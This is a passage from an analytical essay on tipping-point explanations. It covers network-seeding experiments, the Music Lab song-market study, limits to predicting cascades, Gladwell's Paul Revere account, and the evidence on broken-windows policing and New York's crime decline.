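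*The Influence "Paradox"* (Hsiao and Christakis, 2026) re-analyses this trial and reviews others. Between 61 and 74.3 per cent of villagers redeemed their multivitamin tickets, depending on how the researchers chose the first recipients, while about 55 per cent redeemed chlorine tickets under every method. The choice of first recipients therefore changed redemption by at most about 13 percentage points, and the method based on friends did better than choosing the best-connected villagers directly. In other trials, targeting well-connected people sometimes helped, as in an anti-smoking programme, and sometimes did no better than random choice, as in an HIV-prevention trial.

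Hsiao and Christakis offer an explanation for these mixed results. If a few people hold most of the ties in a village, their followers have few ties to one another, so nobody else is around to reinforce the new behaviour. In the villages where Kim and colleagues had targeted well-connected people, chlorine use was lower where ties were more concentrated. For multivitamins the relationship was slightly positive, mostly because of one village. Hsiao and Christakis regard chlorine as the behaviour that needs more reinforcement because fewer people adopted it, but people may just have wanted it less. Nine villages per product are too few to tell. A better design would vary reinforcement directly. Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025) did this in the country-scale marketing experiment reported in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*. They randomly exposed people to either one or two friends who had been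 encouraged to share a coupon for mobile data.

Hsiao and Christakis's review also cites several studies, including Sinan Aral and Dylan Walker's 2012 work on Facebook, as evidence that people at the centre of a network are often more resistant to change and slower to adopt. Persuading them to go first may therefore take more resources. By contrast, cascades became enormous in the simulation where Cachero made the best-connected people unusually easy to persuade.

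The most favourable evidence for choosing seeds carefully comes from a much larger Honduran trial with 24,702 people in 176 villages. In *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, Airoldi and Christakis (2024) randomly assigned villages to different ways of choosing the first households to teach and measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitudes and practices. When the trial chose friends of random people, fewer households had to be taught to reach a given level of uptake. Knowledge spread more readily than behaviour, and Airoldi and Christakis detected effects up to two steps from the people taught. *Algorithms for seeding social networks* (Alexander, Forastiere and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in urban India in which choosing seeds by their place in the network also substantially raised adoption, partly among people whom nobody had targeted. The researchers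 call this an artificial tipping point, but better-placed seeds would also raise adoption if the response were proportional.

### What a little advertising does to hubs

Seeding can work well in villages that get little outside information about a new practice. In *Network hubs cease to be influential*, Rossman and Fisher (2021) simulated what happens when people can also learn from advertising or the news. They put the Bass model on a network, so that word of mouth depends on the share of a person's own contacts who have adopted. They compared starting with the most central person, who lies on the most shortest paths between others, with starting with a random person. Without advertising and with strong word of mouth, an innovation that started with the central person reached half of a 1,000-person network over twice as fast as one that started with a random person. In email networks from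 Enron and the Democratic National Committee, the central person's advantage was about tenfold.

Researchers measured advertising as a percentage of the level that would reach everybody within 100 periods in half of their trials. At 0.26 per cent of that level, the advantage of starting with a central person had fallen sharply, and above 3 per cent it was almost gone. Advertising makes a few people adopt all over the network, and each of them becomes another starting point, so the position of the first one soon matters little. When the researchers started with several people instead of one, choosing them carefully gave a much smaller advantage, but advertising reduced it less.

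The simulation measures only the speed of adoption. In a Bass-type model everybody adopts eventually, so it cannot be used to test whether a well-connected person might keep something from dying out. It fits the tetracycline case, in which a company contacted every doctor in the country and the influence of the doctors' networks became hard to detect.

These studies support a modest version of the influentials hypothesis. Some people spread things further than others on average, and choosing well whom to start with can raise adoption where there is little advertising. But none of the studies identified a few people whose conversion carried a population past a critical level, and on Twitter, most users whose follower counts and track records resembled those of successful influencers did not start large cascades. Anyone who credits a past change to a few remarkable people therefore also needs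 to explain why so many similar people had no such effect.

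## How tipping stories are built after the event

Most people who explain a change by a tipping point in popular accounts start after the change has happened and work backwards to its cause. They nearly always find a candidate, because every large change has early participants, and some of them will have been well connected, persuasive or in an unusual position. They rarely mention similar people who took part in things that failed to spread.

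### Revere, Dawes and the other riders

Gladwell's account of Paul Revere is better than most because it includes a comparison. In a passage that O'Malley reproduces in *Paul Revere tipping point*, Gladwell calls Revere's ride of April 1775 perhaps the most famous historical example of a word-of-mouth epidemic. Revere rode north and west of Boston with the news that British troops were coming, and people in the countryside took up arms. William Dawes, a tanner, set out at the same time with the same message and rode through just as many towns, but few people responded. Gladwell concludes that Revere's news tipped because of the differences between the two men.

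Revere and Dawes took different roads through different towns and knew different people there, and with only one rider of each kind, nobody can tell which difference mattered. Gladwell infers that Dawes lacked Revere's social gifts because hardly anyone on record remembered him from that night. This reasoning is circular, because it uses Dawes's failure to raise the alarm as evidence of the trait that is supposed to have caused the failure. According to a reader's letter published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Gladwell took the facts from a book by the historian David Hackett Fischer, who finds it inconceivable that Dawes spoke to nobody along the way.

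The town of Waltham, on Dawes's route, raises a similar problem. So few Waltham men fought the next day that some historians concluded the town was strongly pro-British. Gladwell argues that the people there never heard the news. A low turnout fits both explanations equally well, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as how the town had voted on earlier quarrels with Britain or when its militia captain received word.

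A proper test would start with a list of people who carried urgent warnings in colonial New England. Researchers would rate how well connected each messenger was before looking at what came of the warnings. The list would include popular riders whose warnings nobody acted on and obscure riders whose warnings spread. A book about social epidemics is likely to leave out both groups.

### Ten successes in 10,000

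A made-up example shows how easily the missing cases can mislead. Suppose companies launch 10,000 products, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a hit. Half of the launches involve a connector, but connectors have no effect.

| | Launches | Expected hits | Expected failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a connector | 5,000 | 5 | 4,995 |
| Without a connector | 5,000 | 5 | 4,995 |

Suppose well-connected people, or "connectors", adopt half of all new products early and tell others about them, whether or not the products go on to succeed. A writer who studies ten hits will find a connector in about five, and each story can be accurate in every detail. The chance of finding at least one such story is over 99 per cent. If connectors had been involved in nine launches out of ten, about nine of the ten hits would feature one. Evidence that connectors matter would have to come from a difference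 between their share of the hits and their share of the failures, and here the two shares are the same.

Comparing the shares is necessary but may not be enough, because ten hits are too few to tell a doubling from no effect. If connectors doubled the chance of a hit and the total stayed at ten, about 6.7 hits would involve a connector on average. But even if connectors did nothing, seven or more of the ten hits would involve one about 17 per cent of the time.

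Sociologists call this mistake selection on the dependent variable, and people in finance call it survivorship bias. In *The Anti-Predictor*, a Scientific American interview, Watts discusses the old story of a sceptic who hears about sailors who prayed and survived a shipwreck, and asks about those who prayed and drowned. Failures are also harder to study because few people write about them. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) describes one documented failure, the first album by the singer Carly Hennessy. MCA Records spent $2.2 million on it, and it sold 378 copies in its first three months. If it had sold millions, the spending would have been an obvious explanation.

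### Why the outcome looks inevitable

People also find it easy to explain whatever they believe has happened. Watts's book *Everything Is Obvious* (2011) opens with a trick that Lazarsfeld, one of the originators of the two-step flow, played on readers some sixty years earlier. As Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated* retells it, Lazarsfeld reported that soldiers from the countryside had better morale than city soldiers in the Second World War, which seems obvious, since country men were used to hard physical work. He then revealed that city men had in fact had higher morale, which also seems obvious, since they were used to crowds and chains of command. Similarly, if the militias had ignored Revere and turned out for Dawes, a writer could have explained that farmers distrusted a well-known agitator but believed a plain tanner.

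Watts's main example in the book is the *Mona Lisa*. For centuries it was one masterpiece among many, and until the 1850s some works by Titian and Raphael were worth almost ten times as much. Experts now attribute its fame to the smile, the soft finish or the strange background. Watts calls this circular. He argues that people choose the criteria for a great painting after deciding which painting is greatest, so the explanation amounts to saying that the *Mona Lisa* is famous for being like the *Mona Lisa*.

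Watts's own account is that the *Mona Lisa*'s rise "all began with a burglary" in 1911, when a Louvre employee walked out with the painting. Parodies, advertisements and further attacks then added to its fame. But this is also a tipping story written after the event, with a small trigger and a change that reinforced itself. Supporting it would require a count of the stolen paintings that the public forgot. Watts's argument works better as a criticism of explanations based on the painting's qualities than as evidence that the burglary made it famous. Watts also says that if history ran again, some other painting would be famous. Nobody can check this for the *Mona Lisa*, but it is possible to check something similar for pop songs.

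### The Music Lab

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. The website randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. One group, the independent condition, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight, called "worlds", also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Each world had about 700 people and started with every count at zero, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times.

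The experiment had two versions. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with download counts beside them. In the second, visitors who could see the counts saw the songs in a single column with the most popular at the top, which made the influence stronger. Visitors in the first version had about a 20 per cent chance of listening to the currently most popular song, against about 7 per cent for a song of average popularity. In the second, the figures were almost 50 per cent and about 5 per cent.

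The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song has them all. They measured unpredictability by the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. The table gives averages from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), a later analysis of the same data.

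| | Inequality (Gini) | Average difference in a song's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First version, independent | 0.25 | 0.5 points |
| First version, with counts | 0.35 | 0.8 points |
| Second version, independent | 0.20 | 0.4 points |
| Second version, with counts | 0.51 | 1.3 points |

The average song received about 2.1 per cent of downloads, so a typical difference of 1.3 percentage points between worlds is large. In both versions, downloads were distributed more unequally in all eight worlds with download counts than in the independent group. Unpredictability was about 50 per cent higher in the second version than in the first, though Salganik and Watts note that the increase narrowly misses statistical significance.

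Songs that did well in the independent group, which the researchers treated as a measure of quality, did better on average elsewhere. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (2007), Watts reports that "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality had only a 50 per cent chance of finishing in the top five for success. Slee's *An Uncertain World III* (2011) describes the result as social influence overwhelming any special quality of particular songs. This overstates the finding, because quality still limited how far a song could rise or fall.

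Each song averaged only about 20 downloads per world, so a few visitors could move a song many places by chance. To allow for this, the researchers repeatedly split the independent group at random into two halves of about 700 and compared them. Krumme and colleagues also simulated the second market with 100,000 listens instead of about 2,500. The differences between worlds shrank to about 1 per cent of their earlier size without counts but only slightly with them, so a larger audience would not have made the winners predictable.

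Salganik and Watts repeated the second version with 2,930 people who were older, more often male and more international. Inequality in the two worlds with counts was similar to before, but the winning songs often differed and unpredictability was lower. They suspect unpredictability fell because the new visitors each listened to about twice as many songs, so good songs were less likely to go unheard. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports a further experiment, with 12,207 people, in which the researchers inverted the songs' displayed popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

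A writer in the world where "Lockdown" came first could have praised its chorus, or tracked down the first person to download it and called that person a connector. The story would have sounded convincing, but in the seven other worlds, with the same song and the same kind of audience, there would have been no such success to explain. Salganik and colleagues likewise write that success will "seem predictable in retrospect" because people who can see one another's choices appear to agree about what is good.

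The Music Lab is also evidence of something like tipping, because positive feedback gave small early differences lasting effects on which songs won. But influence mainly moved downloads from some songs to others. Visitors who saw the download counts downloaded 1.2 songs each in the first version and 1.4 in the second, compared with 1.1 and 1.5 in the independent groups. The experiment was not designed to test whether influence changes the total, but the winning song can be very hard to predict even when people download about the same amount of music. Krumme and colleagues found that the counts affected which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Influence is probably stronger in real markets, as Salganik and colleagues expect, because those have advertising, reviews and friends.

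### How much anyone could have known beforehand

If a tipping story identifies the real causes of a success, someone who knew those causes in advance should have been able to predict it, at least roughly. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict success on Twitter with far more information than a historian has. They took 852 million posts containing links from February 2015, fitted models to the first three weeks and predicted how often users would repost the links from the final week. They scored the models by R², the share of the variation in the number of reposts that a model accounts for. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model did no better than guessing the average.

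Content information, including a post's topic and how well the same link had done before, gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave nearly 0.2. Adding how often the user's earlier posts had been reposted raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for posts with complete information. Bakshy and colleagues had reached 0.34 in an earlier study. Martin and colleagues found that past reposts alone did almost as well as everything else combined, and they suspect that much of the remaining variation is due to chance rather than missing data.

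To test this, they simulated cascades on a network of 7 million users, where they could know everything relevant. When every item was equally infectious, a perfectly informed forecaster could reach an R² of about 0.93 under realistic conditions. When infectiousness varied by just 15 per cent, the best possible score fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew each item's exact infectiousness and who had posted it. Small errors in judging infectiousness lowered the score further. Ormerod and Evans (2011), in *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents facing binary outcomes*, found similar limits in a threshold model. Facts available beforehand explained between 32 and 46 per cent of the variation in cascade size, depending on the type of network.

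Many published forecasts look more accurate than they otherwise would because they use what Martin and colleagues call peeking, which means predicting a cascade's final size after watching how it starts. This works because things that are popular early tend to stay popular. Such a forecast can be useful to a marketer, but it does not explain why the thing became popular. A tipping story that attributes a product's success to its early momentum also leaves this unexplained.

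These limits apply to individual cases. In the *Scientific American* interview, Watts offers to bet $100 that a book about a boy wizard is more likely to sell well than one about differential equations. R² is also sensitive to a few enormous cascades, and reposting is only one kind of success. An event nobody could have predicted may still have an explanation, just as an investigator can establish why a particular car crashed. But the investigator has tested brakes and tyres on thousands of other cars, and the writer of a tipping story usually has no comparable evidence.

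### Explanations that make sense

Watts (2014), in *Common sense and sociological explanations*, argues that professional sociologists make a similar mistake. Many of their explanations account for what people did by their intentions, beliefs, circumstances and opportunities. Because these explanations make the behaviour understandable, readers assume they identify its cause. Watts prefers the philosopher James Woodward's standard, which requires an explanation to show how the result would have differed if the supposed cause had been different. Woodward regards anything else as description or storytelling. Watts concludes that sociologists should judge explanations by their predictions, and that they will increasingly have to choose between unsatisfying scientific explanations and satisfying unscientific stories.

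Turco and Zuckerman (2017), in *Verstehen for Sociology*, accept that some explanations let readers empathise with the people involved while others identify causes, and that sociologists often pursue the first kind without the second. They nevertheless defend *verstehen*, Max Weber's word for understanding action from the inside. Watts replied that the two sides were closer than Turco and Zuckerman thought, and that much of their objection rested on a misunderstanding. A reviewer in The Daily Beast (2011) had raised a more awkward objection to Watts's earlier book. The reviewer noted that Watts doubts common sense even when it predicts correctly, since a correct prediction may be luck, so the problem cannot just be that people use common sense after the event. Watts partly answered this in his 2014 article by treating prediction as necessary but not sufficient for a scientific explanation.

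Critics have raised the same complaint about Gladwell's *Revenge of the Tipping Point* (2024), which returns to the subject of his first book. He has since retracted the first book's account of New York's falling crime. One blog review, *Malcolm Gladwell, Revenge of the Tipping Point* (2024), argues that if the conditions for a tipping point are as visible as Gladwell writes, somebody should have seen at least one coming. Yet nobody predicted that the sitcom *Will & Grace* would change American politics, or that the consulting firm McKinsey would help turn the painkiller OxyContin into a public disaster. The reviewer accuses Gladwell of "successfully predicting the past". This is a fair challenge to the claim that the conditions are visible, although a change can have causes that nobody noticed at the time.

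### What a good story can do

Gladwell's reply that academic work misses the bigger picture has some merit. Experiments on songs and reposts leave out most of what matters in a revolution, and a story can suggest causes that nobody would have thought to measure. Historians also reconstruct the sequence of events from letters, diaries and official records and check each link, rather than just choosing an appealing cause. Political scientists call this process tracing. In Revere's case, historians could establish which captains he woke, whom those captains told and when each company mustered.

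An account of Paul Revere's ride can show that the alarm travelled through his contacts. It cannot by itself show that a less popular rider would have failed, but it can suggest a prediction to test against evidence the writer has not yet examined. If Revere's connections mattered, towns where he knew the local leaders should have mustered earlier than equally distant towns on his route where he knew nobody. If his speed or the quality of the road mattered more, both groups should have mustered at about the same time.

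The idea behind connectors has already been tested. Gladwell's "law of the few" implies that messages between strangers mostly pass through a small number of unusually well-connected people. Watts and colleagues asked large numbers of people to forward an e-mail towards a stranger through somebody they knew, and found no such hubs. *Scientific American*'s interviewer objected that people might not want to bother their most influential contacts with a trivial favour, and Watts agreed that passing on an e-mail is not a model of influence. Still, the law made a prediction specific enough to be wrong, unlike the account of Revere and Dawes.

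### Three questions for an after-the-fact account

The claim about *Will & Grace* shows what to ask of any tipping story.

- **Did anyone name the critical level in advance?** An account that locates the tipping point only after the curve has turned upward can place it anywhere. Nobody had specified what audience or what level of public support would make opinion on gay rights change quickly.
- **Does the account count the failures?** The relevant group is every popular programme with a political or moral message, including those that changed nobody's mind. The 2024 review mentions one, *Mr. Birchum*, which it calls a global laughingstock.
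- **Would a common cause produce the same curve?** If younger and more tolerant people were gradually replacing older ones, and more gay people were coming out to their families, support would have risen with or without the programme. The sitcom account would have to predict something different, such as a faster rise among viewers than among similar people who never watched.

An account that fails on all three may still be true, but its being easy to believe is no evidence for it.

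## The New York City crime decline

Murders in New York City fell 70 per cent, from 2,262 in 1990 to 671 in 1999, according to Washington Monthly, though other counts for 1990 differ slightly. By 2018 the number was 295, according to Vital City's *New York City's Crime Puzzle*. Shootings fell from more than 5,000 in 1993 to 688 in 2025, the fewest since the city began tracking them, although they roughly doubled for a time in 2020 and 2021. The city had 584 shootings and 253 murders in the first 11 months of 2026, both record lows for that part of the year (NYPD, 2026).

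Gladwell made the crime decline of the 1990s central to *The Tipping Point*. In a TED talk, *The Tipping Point I Got Wrong*, Gladwell (2024) recalls that the idea came from a 1991 article by Jonathan Crane, which argued that social problems in poor neighbourhoods spread like viruses. Gladwell concluded that New York had been through a crime epidemic, and that epidemics can collapse suddenly.

### Broken windows

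The small push in Gladwell's account was the policing of minor disorder. In 1982 James Q. Wilson and George Kelling argued in the *Atlantic Monthly* that graffiti, litter, public drunkenness and similar disorder frighten residents, who avoid the streets or move away. Those who stay have less control over public places, which creates a positive feedback in which disorder brings more disorder and eventually serious crime. Potential offenders may also take an unrepaired window as a sign that nobody will stop them. Harcourt and Ludwig's *Broken Windows* (2006) quotes a passage in which Wilson and Kelling advise the police to look for neighbourhoods "at the tipping point", where public order is deteriorating but not yet lost.

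William Bratton applied the theory on the subway as transit police chief in 1990 and across the city when he became police commissioner in 1994 under Mayor Rudy Giuliani. The police made many more arrests for misdemeanours, minor crimes such as dodging a subway fare.

For the policing of minor offences to have tipped crime into decline, it must have reduced disorder, and less disorder must have reduced serious crime. Each fall in serious crime must then have caused a further fall, large enough to keep the process going without more policing. Researchers have mostly tested whether the policing reduced crime at all, and a sceptic about tipping points could accept that it did.

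### When crime fell, and where else

Crime began to fall before the police adopted the policy citywide. The major crime rate last peaked between 1988 and 1990, according to Vital City, and a speaker in WGBH's *How a Theory of Crime and Policing Was Born* (2017) says crime was already starting to fall before Giuliani's election. Misdemeanour arrests stayed within their usual range from 1982 to 1994, then nearly doubled by 2000. Bratton's subway campaign could have contributed to the early decline, but it covered only the transit system.

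Crime also fell in Washington, Los Angeles, Boston and Dallas. The economist Steven Levitt argued in 2004 that new policing strategies probably explain little of the national decline, because crime fell even in cities whose police did not adopt them. Policing may still have had an effect in New York, where crime fell more steeply than in most places, but this leaves much less for it to explain. As a hypothetical illustration, if national causes alone would have halved New York's murders by 1999, to about 1,130, local causes would have to explain only the further fall to 671, a cut of about 40 per cent instead of 70. Starting with the city where crime fell furthest also means selecting on the outcome, so some of the extra fall may be luck.

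The recent record lows raise the same problem. Police Commissioner Jessica Tisch credits the 2026 figures to the department's "data driven precision policing strategy", but homicides also fell in other cities. In 2025, Los Angeles had its lowest homicide rate since 1959, San Francisco had its fewest murders since 1954, and murders in Chicago fell by 30 per cent.

### Arrests and crime in 75 precincts

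Comparing police precincts within New York can avoid some of the difficulty of comparing it with other cities. In *Do Police Matter?* (2001), Kelling and Sousa compared the city's 75 precincts from 1989 to 1998 and found that violent crime fell faster in those with more misdemeanour arrests. They estimated that about 28 additional arrests prevented one violent crime, and that broken windows policing had prevented over 60,000 violent crimes. They found no link between the decline and falling crack cocaine use or the number of young men.

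In 2005 the economists Hope Corman and Naci Mocan reached a partly similar conclusion from monthly figures for the whole city. They estimated that a 10 per cent rise in misdemeanour arrests reduced robberies by 2.5 to 3.2 per cent and car thefts by 1.6 to 2.1 per cent. They found no strong evidence of an effect on other crimes. If the same relationship held over a larger range, doubling the arrests would reduce robberies by about 16 to 20 per cent. That effect is worthwhile but smooth, and it leaves the fall in murders unexplained.

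Other researchers found smaller effects in New York's arrest data. In *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, Braga, Schnell and Welsh (2024) list two 2007 studies that found small effects, one led by Steven Messner and the other by Richard Rosenfeld, and two that found none, one by Harcourt and Ludwig and the other by David Greenberg in 2014.

### What goes up must come down

Harcourt and Ludwig think that Sousa and Kelling mistook regression to the mean for an effect of policing. An extreme value tends to be followed by a less extreme one, because part of what made it extreme was temporary. In New York the temporary factor was probably the crack epidemic, which drove up violence in the late 1980s and began to ebb in the early 1990s. The precincts where crime had risen most could therefore be expected to see the largest declines. Police also made the most misdemeanour arrests in those precincts,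 so crime would have fallen most where arrests were highest even if the arrests had no effect.

Sousa and Kelling would not share their data, so Harcourt and Ludwig assembled the same kind of data. They first reproduced the original pattern. For each additional misdemeanour arrest in a precinct's yearly average, annual violent crimes fell by about 0.30 more between 1989 and 1998. When they compared precincts with similar levels of violent crime in 1989, the difference dropped to about 0.08. When they also accounted for poverty, population and the number of officers, it was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant.

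They also objected that Sousa and Kelling had compared the average level of arrests with the change in crime. In their hypothetical example, arrests in one precinct fall from 150 to 50 over two years while violent crimes fall from 500 to 300. In another, arrests fall from 75 to 25 and violent crimes from 500 to 450. The first precinct has more arrests on average and a larger fall in crime, so the method would credit arrests with reducing crime. Yet crime fell in both precincts as arrests fell, and it fell more where arrests fell more.

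Harcourt and Ludwig's comparison of changes in arrests with changes in violence is less clear than they suggest. They write that, if anything, rising arrests went with rising violence. However, their estimates are negative in all six versions of the analysis, and three are statistically significant. The estimate is close to zero only when they include every control. Their verdict on the New York data is "not proven", which seems right.

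Harcourt and Ludwig object to the citywide evidence because too many things changed in New York during the 1990s. They illustrate this with a joke, the "Broken Yankees Hypothesis", that winning baseball teams bring New Yorkers together and so reduce violence. The Yankees' running total of World Series titles tracks the fall in murders, and the relationship is often statistically significant. Corman and Mocan's study is stronger than this because it controlled for unemployment, the minimum wage, imprisonment and police numbers. But one city's history offers few ways to separate a policy's effect from everything else that happened at the same time.

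### Moving people away from disorder

Harcourt and Ludwig used a federal housing experiment, Moving to Opportunity, to test whether disorder affects crime. Between 1994 and 1997, some 4,600 low-income families in New York and four other cities volunteered for the programme. Officials randomly offered some families a voucher that they could use only in a neighbourhood with a poverty rate of 10 per cent or less. Others got an ordinary housing voucher, and a control group got neither. Not everyone moved, but families offered vouchers ended up on average in places with less litter, graffiti, public drinking and drug dealing.

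About five years later, people in the control group averaged 1.12 arrests. Those offered the restricted voucher averaged 0.03 more, a difference well within the range of chance. The margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 6 per cent across everyone offered the voucher. Compared with the control group, women and girls offered the restricted voucher had slightly fewer arrests and men and boys slightly more, though neither difference was statistically significant. The men and boys had significantly more arrests for property crime.

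This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that people commit fewer crimes simply because their surroundings are orderly. It is weaker evidence about whether cleaning up a neighbourhood reduces crime, since a cleanup might also deter outsiders or encourage residents to intervene. The new neighbourhoods were also richer, and police there may have been more likely to make an arrest.

Other research on disorder is also mixed. Robert Sampson and Stephen Raudenbush sent observers along every street in 196 Chicago census tracts and compared visible disorder with crime. Once they took account of other features of the neighbourhoods, the link disappeared in four of five tests, including the one for homicide. Critics replied that disorder might raise crime by producing some of those features, such as weak trust among neighbours, in which case the adjustment would hide a real effect. In a randomised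 trial in Philadelphia, planting grass and trees on vacant lots reduced shootings by almost 7 per cent, and mowing the lots and removing rubbish reduced them by 9 per cent. Disorder can therefore matter, but these reductions are much smaller than New York's crime decline.

### When the police stopped

Gladwell changed his mind because of what happened when New York gave up mass stop-and-frisk, the practice of stopping people on the street and searching them for weapons. Police made nearly 700,000 stops in 2011. After a federal judge ruled against the practice in 2013, in *Floyd v. City of New York*, the number fell to fewer than 50,000. Gladwell says that he, the police, the city government and the judge all expected crime to rise. Instead, crime fell again, and by 2019 he considered New York as safe as Paris. "I was wrong," he told the audience about his explanation of the 1990s decline,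 adding that he should have presented it as what he believed at the time.

The ruling is good evidence that the city did not need hundreds of thousands of stops a year to keep crime down. It is less informative about broken windows. Braga and colleagues excluded programmes that used only stop-and-frisk from their review of disorder policing, because these mostly aim to deter people from carrying guns. The tactic also emerged years after Bratton left in 1996, according to Washington Monthly, so it cannot have started the decline.

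The ruling is also a poor test of tipping. If the policing of the 1990s had pushed New York past a critical level into a stable low-crime state, crime should have stayed low after the policing stopped. The predicted rebound would have fit a policy that worked only while it was in force, but crime did not rebound. So the evidence that changed Gladwell's mind counts against stop-and-frisk more than against a tipping point. He withdrew his explanation of the cause but did not discuss whether crime spreads and collapses like an epidemic.

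A police slowdown in late 2014 and early 2015 provided another test. During a dispute with the mayor, officers sharply cut back on stops, summonses and arrests for minor offences. Christopher Sullivan and Zachary O'Keeffe (2017), in *Evidence that curtailing proactive policing can reduce major crime*, found that complaints of major crimes such as burglary and felony assault fell during the slowdown and shortly afterwards. The slowdown lasted only weeks, and people may report fewer crimes when the police seem unlikely to respond. Still, if minor arrests strongly reduced major crime in the short run, complaints should have risen. Vital City's *Weighing the Impacts of Policing* describes similar research that uses the temporary drop in arrests after an officer dies on duty and casts doubt on how much low-level arrests add to public safety.

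Arrests of all kinds in the first three quarters of the year rose from 141,063 in 2022 to 212,486 in 2025, while the crime rate hardly changed. Vital City blames the poor quality of the arrests, since prosecutors now decline to prosecute 18.5 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent in 2019.

### Fifty-nine tests of disorder policing

Evidence from elsewhere is more favourable to policing disorder. Braga and colleagues collected 59 tests comparing places where police targeted disorder with places where they did not. Twelve were randomised trials. Only one took place in New York, and its results appeared in 1990, before the policy that Gladwell described.

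For the 54 tests with enough data, they calculated a ratio of crime counts:

ratio = (treated area before × control area after) / (treated area after × control area before).

A ratio above 1 means that crime fell more, or rose less, in the treated area than in the control area. The average was about 1.26, which Braga and colleagues describe as a 26 per cent reduction. But this ratio implies that treated areas had 1/1.26, or 79 per cent, of the crime they would have had if they had followed the control areas, a reduction of about 21 per cent. The last column of the table converts their other results in the same way.

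| Type of policing | Tests | Natural log of the ratio (95% interval) | Crime compared with control areas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All disorder policing | 54 | 0.233 (0.122 to 0.344) | 21% lower |
| Community and problem-solving | 35 | 0.286 (0.142 to 0.430) | 25% lower |
| Aggressive order maintenance | 19 | 0.090 (−0.077 to 0.258) | 9% lower, not significant |

In community and problem-solving programmes, police work with residents, landlords and city agencies to change the places where crime concentrates. Aggressive order maintenance relies on arrests, summonses and stops, as New York's policy largely did. The average effect of the aggressive programmes was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from 8 per cent more crime to 23 per cent less, so a useful effect remains possible. The comparison between the two styles is also uneven, because about 60 per cent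 of the problem-solving studies focused on small "hot spots" of crime, where policing of any kind tends to work better, compared with about 24 per cent of the aggressive ones.

Crime also fell by about 19 per cent in areas next to the treated ones, relative to areas next to the controls. Of the review's results, this one most resembles a change spreading by itself, but offenders may not have known where the extra policing ended. Few evaluations checked whether less disorder made residents less afraid and more willing to keep order themselves, which is the loop in Wilson and Kelling's theory. Those that did found little evidence of it. Kelling later called broken windows a metaphor meant to inspire the police to prevent crime.

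### Rival causes and the case for the police

Levitt attributed the national decline to more police officers, more imprisonment, the end of the crack epidemic and the legalisation of abortion in the early 1970s. Other researchers have proposed a stronger economy, an ageing population, less exposure to lead, and better car locks. Sousa and Kelling rejected crack as an explanation, but they measured it by cocaine-related hospital discharges in each borough, a crude guide to drug markets in the city's 75 precincts. Harcourt and Ludwig admit that they had no good measure of crack either.

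Some of these explanations allow a large role for the police. Levitt's includes the number of officers, and Braga and colleagues cite the criminologist Franklin Zimring's 2012 book among the work that gives the NYPD at least part of the credit. Peter Moskos, a sociologist and former police officer, argues more strongly for the police's role in *Back from the Brink*, a history of the decline based on interviews with participants. According to Washington Monthly's review, he argues that the police made New York safer, not just that they made people feel safer. The interviewees give much of the credit to CompStat, a system in which police chiefs used up-to-date crime figures to question precinct commanders and move officers where they were needed.

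The review acknowledges that Moskos offers no systematic causal test. People who worked hard on a policy are likely to believe that it succeeded, and the officers' accounts cannot show what would have happened without their work. Smithsonian Magazine's *Sorry, Malcolm Gladwell, NYC's Drop in Crime Not Due to Broken Window* reports research that found no basis for crediting CompStat with the decline. But first-hand accounts are good evidence of what the police did, and Bratton's team changed how the department set priorities, judged its commanders and deployed its officers. If Moskos is right, New York's crime fell because of a large and sustained effort, so a small push isn't needed to explain it.

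### Working and tipping

A policy can reduce crime substantially without pushing it past a tipping point. Suppose better policing directly prevents 20 per cent of serious crimes, and each crime prevented stops another 0.3 on average by reducing retaliation and imitation. With this feedback, the total reduction is 20/(1 − 0.3), or about 29 per cent. If the police did half as much and directly prevented 10 per cent, the total would be about 14 per cent. The feedback increases the policy's effect by about 43 per cent, but the total reduction is still proportional to the direct effect.

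The studies most favourable to the police also describe proportional effects. Sousa and Kelling estimated that police prevented one violent crime for every 28 arrests, a constant rate with no threshold of enforcement at which crime falls sharply. Because they fitted a straight line, their analysis could not have found a threshold even if one existed. Researchers could look for one by checking whether additional arrests had a much larger effect in precincts near some critical level of disorder, and whether crime there stayed low after the arrests stopped.

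The pace of the decline does not show whether New York passed a tipping point. Murders fell by an average of about 13 per cent a year from 1990 to 1999 and about 4 per cent a year from 1999 to 2018. Cases in an epidemic that is dying out can fall at a steady rate, but so can crime when policing, drug markets or the age of the population change gradually. Murders remained low long after the policies of the 1990s had changed, as one would expect if the city had tipped. Yet murders have also fallen to their lowest levels in decades in Los Angeles, Chicago and San Francisco, so New York's low numbers may owe more to conditions that these cities share than to anything its police set off in the 1990s.

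## Why abrupt individual decisions can add up to smooth change

People often change their behaviour abruptly, as when a commuter sells the car, a worker joins a strike, or a family gives up an old custom. A society made up of such people can still change smoothly. Whether it does depends on how widely people differ in what would make them switch, and on how strongly each person's choice affects everyone else's.

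### Counting the people near the line

Suppose that a million commuters each have a petrol price above which they would take the train instead of driving, and that these limits are spread evenly from £1 to £3 a litre. If petrol rises from £1.50 to £1.51, the 5,000 commuters whose limits lie between those prices switch. If it rises by 2p, 10,000 switch. Each of them switches completely and no one else changes, yet the number who switch is proportional to the price rise.

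In general, for a small push,

change in the share of people acting ≈ density × push,

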